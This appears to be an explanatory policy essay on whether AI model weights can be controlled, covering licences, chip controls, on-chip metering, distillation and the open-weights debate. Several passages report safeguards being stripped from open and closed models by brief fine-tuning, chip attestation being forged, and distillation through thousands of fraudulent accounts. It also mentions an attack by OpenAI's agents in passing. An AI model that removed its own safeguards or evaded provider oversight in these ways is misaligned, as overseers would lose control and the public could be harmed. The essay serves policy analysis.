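Hugging Face cannot recall copies or remove files from other sites. Gomes reports that it hosted more than two million public models by 2025 and that users increasingly upload modified versions of existing ones, so it has a lot to check. A list of hashes like the one for child abuse images would identify exact copies of a banned model. But retraining or compressing the weights changes every ordinary hash, and no equivalent for models of PhotoDNA, which can recognise altered images, seems to be in general use.

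The developer is therefore the last party that can decide anything. The US telecommunications agency NTIA suggested in 2024 that the government could require staged releases, in which access widens as the developer studies the risks. This might work for developers the government can punish. But Henderson and colleagues point out that every developer able to train a comparable model would have to accept the same limits.

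Many of the strongest open models in 2026 came from Chinese developers, so American law cannot easily stop their publication. China could stop it but has so far embraced open weights. The United States could instead restrict domestic use of these models. International Business Times' *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026) notes that, awkwardly for supporters of this idea, the open model that helped Hugging Face respond to the attack by OpenAI's agents was Chinese.

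### Why copyright and licences give developers weak claims

Developers often publish weights under a licence that forbids certain uses, such as spreading disinformation. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that American courts would enforce many of these terms. Copyright protects creative expression, but weights are numbers that a training process produces, and a court could regard them as purely functional. A licence gives permission to do something copyright would otherwise forbid, so if weights have no copyright, there may be nothing to license.

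A developer could still rely on contract law, but a contract binds only the people who made it. Suppose a company publishes a model under terms that forbid military use. A user accepts the terms, downloads the file and posts it elsewhere, and a drone maker downloads that second copy. The company may have a contract claim against the user, but it has none against the drone maker, which never agreed to the terms. Even the claim against the user may fail, because some courts refuse to enforce a contract that forbids copying that copyright law allows.

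Terms that forbid customers to train competing models are even harder to enforce, since a court may find that they restrain competition. Henderson and Lemley found that developers had suspended accounts but that none had sued for damages or an injunction. Developers did not sue even when companies used open image models to make sexual images of people without their consent. The San Francisco City Attorney sued those companies instead.

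The doubts matter less for takedown notices. A library that ignores a notice risks liability if the copyright turns out to be valid, so removing the file is usually cheaper than testing the question. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI are harmful and ban those. Such bans would bind everyone, including people who never accepted a licence, and public prosecutors could enforce them without owning the model.

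### Moving control from the file to the chips

Weights are useless without hardware, so some proposals would control the chips that run them instead of the weights themselves. The largest models need many chips. The 4-bit version of Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes and an Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights takes at least 18 H100s (1,400 ÷ 80 = 17.5). The chips also need memory for the conversations they are processing, so an operator would more likely use three standard servers with eight chips each.

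But 24 chips is not many. Renting them at $2 per chip per hour would cost about $35,000 a month. Twenty-four chips is about 3% of the threshold in the November 2026 data centre rule, so a Chinese company could run 31 copies of Kimi K3 without reaching it. By Epoch AI's median estimate, enough chips have been smuggled to run about 27,000 copies.

Compression and smaller models reduce the requirement further, as this calculation shows. The figures cover the weights alone.

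| Model | Bits per parameter | Size of file | Minimum number of 80-gigabyte chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 trillion parameters | 8 | 2.8 terabytes | 35 |
| 2.8 trillion parameters | 4 | 1.4 terabytes | 18 |
| 2.8 trillion parameters | 2 | 700 gigabytes | 9 |
| 70 billion parameters | 4 | 35 gigabytes | 1 |
| 30 billion parameters | 4 | 15 gigabytes | 1, or a good gaming card |

Compressing a model to 2 bits usually makes it noticeably worse, and a model with 30 billion parameters cannot do everything that one with 2.8 trillion can. But small models keep improving. Gomes points to the Qwen3.5 family of February 2026, whose smaller versions came with compressed files to run on personal computers. Someone who accepts slower responses can also keep most of a large model in ordinary computer memory, which is much cheaper than memory on AI chips.

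The cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 also fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, according to Stanford AI Index figures cited by Gomes. Hardware got about 30% cheaper each year, so most of the saving must have come from better models and software. Chip controls therefore delay the use of any given level of ability by less each year, although the newest models remain expensive.

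Chip supply still limits how many AI agents someone can run at once. A government that wanted millions of them to do office work or write software would need far more than 24 chips, and would notice a shortage. A criminal group that wants one capable assistant would not notice one, so hardware controls are a reasonable way to slow a rival economy but a poor way to keep a dangerous skill from a small group.

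### Binding weights to particular chips

Engineers have proposed making chips do some of the enforcing. The proposals differ a lot in how close they are to working.

Encryption is the most advanced safeguard. A developer encrypts the weights and releases the key only to a chip that proves it is genuine and running approved software. Nvidia's H100 already supports this method, which could let a developer use a foreign data centre without giving the staff there a readable copy. But in October 2025 academic researchers forged such proofs with equipment that cost less than $1,000, although they needed physical access to the server. Encryption also cannot protect a copy that is already readable, so it can help with closed weights but not open ones.

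Other designs would make the chip itself prevent unauthorised work. Ansari describes one that spreads about 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. Each block holds an allowance that runs down as the chip computes, and the chip stops unless somebody renews its licence. The blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. Another design puts a guard processor in a sealed case to check everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. This is easier to protect physically, but a single break-in would defeat it, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, and these could enforce a limit sooner. Ansari considers this the weakest option against a determined opponent, because the counters were designed for debugging and the chip's control software can access them.

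In April 2026 Ansari rated on-chip metering as still needing research and development. He cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and that the new chips would take another four years to spread widely. If the companies had started that month, metering would become widespread between late 2031 and 2034. Chips already sold would lack it, and a buyer who expected the change could stock up beforehand.

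A further problem with metering is that a chip that counts operations can limit how much its owner computes but cannot identify which model is running. To block a particular stolen or open model, the chip would have to detect every compressed or retrained version of it. Requiring a licence for every large job would avoid this, but would give whoever issues the licences power over every legitimate user of the chip.

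Henderson and colleagues tried to build the protection into the weights instead. During training, their method repeatedly simulates an attacker retraining the model for a harmful task, and adjusts the weights so that the retraining works badly. In a small experiment with a language model that was tiny by 2026 standards, they largely prevented the model from learning to identify a person's gender, while it could still learn to classify professions. Henderson and Lemley acknowledge that an attacker with full access and unlimited resources can always break such safeguards, so the method could make misuse harder but not rule it out.

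### Distillation takes the ability and leaves the file

A company that cannot get a model's weights can still train its own model on the answers the first one gives. This takes chips and a reasonably good starting model, but the original weights never leave the developer's servers.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges. The average is fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which would not look unusual for a busy programmer. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a congressional committee the same month. Both companies compete with the developers they accuse, and outsiders cannot check their account records. However, the companies can directly observe the conduct they describe, and the method is well known.

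It is less clear how much ability distillation transfers. Arnav Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023 that models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its style but gained little on tasks those answers did not cover. Results were much better when the model being trained also saw the reasoning behind the answers. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples from its R1 model, most of which included R1's reasoning, and the smaller models became far better at mathematics and programming.

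Leading American developers therefore hide most of their models' reasoning. In October 2026 the security company Xint said that a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process had let its researchers move this reasoning from one model to another, and that this could make distillation cheaper (Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*). Xint did not show that Chinese developers had used the flaw. OpenAI has since fixed it, according to thezvi.

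The three instruments can do more about distillation than about a stolen file, because the distiller needs continued service. A developer can close accounts, limit requests and look for groups of accounts that send coordinated queries. It can also warn its competitors through the Frontier Model Forum. Payment checks should help, since anyone who wants thousands of accounts has to find thousands of ways to pay. Spammers found card accounts much harder to replace than web addresses. But when someone buys stolen access from LLMjackers, the bill and the payment record stay with the victim.

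Governments have fewer tools. Export law does not clearly treat a model's answers as controlled items, and Henderson and Lemley expect little help from the federal laws on copyright circumvention and computer fraud. The US government could still put a company on the Entity List for distilling American models. Listing would restrict the company's chip supply, but a developer such as DeepSeek already needs a licence for the best chips, so it has less to lose than a company that can buy them freely.

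### The dispute over open weights

The main argument for restricting open weights is that nobody can supervise how people use them. Developers of closed models can watch for misuse and act on it. Anthropic, for example, banned and reported accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. With an open model, no provider sees the requests, and users can remove the safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute found that a few dozen training examples and several minutes can be enough to remove them.

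Gomes replies that closed models have much the same weakness. In one experiment, researchers removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten examples through the company's own customisation service, for less than $0.20. This is a fair criticism of any policy that assumes closed models are safe, but the comparison is limited because OpenAI could inspect such jobs, block them and withdraw the altered model.

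His warning that restrictions would push users out of sight is plausible, but his evidence is mostly chip smuggling and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using banned AI tools. Neither directly shows what people do when a government restricts weights.

The argument about dependence is stronger. In 2024 only 30 countries had public cloud centres with AI chips, and the United States and China together had almost as many of these centres as all other countries combined. A country without the means to train a large model can still download one, adapt it to its own language and keep its data at home. After the Fable 5 order, having its own copy also protects the country from losing access overnight.

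In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models. Anthropic, which did not sign, sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial interest in the dispute, as Nvidia does.

The question's urgency depends partly on how far open models trail closed ones. The best recent comparison comes from July 2026, when British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3's hacking skills. Woodward and Rogoyski report the results.

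| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in browser software that the model could exploit to run any code it chose, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a simulated company network with 32 steps | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete takeovers of that network in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 for the strongest |

Kimi K3 was therefore well behind on the hardest tasks, but it was ahead of earlier open models, scoring 32% overall on the browser test against 24% for the previous best. One success in ten may be enough for a criminal who can keep trying, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The evaluators had switched off some safeguards on the closed models, so ordinary customers would have got less help from those models than the table shows. The results cover only one field and one summer, and Moonshot had updated the model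 to version 3.1 by late October.

If open models continue to lag behind closed ones, governments and software companies get some warning. They can see what a closed model can do and repair the weaknesses it finds before anyone can download a model with the same skill. Restricting an open model is worthwhile mainly when it would be the first open model with a dangerous ability and its developer is somewhere the restriction can be enforced.
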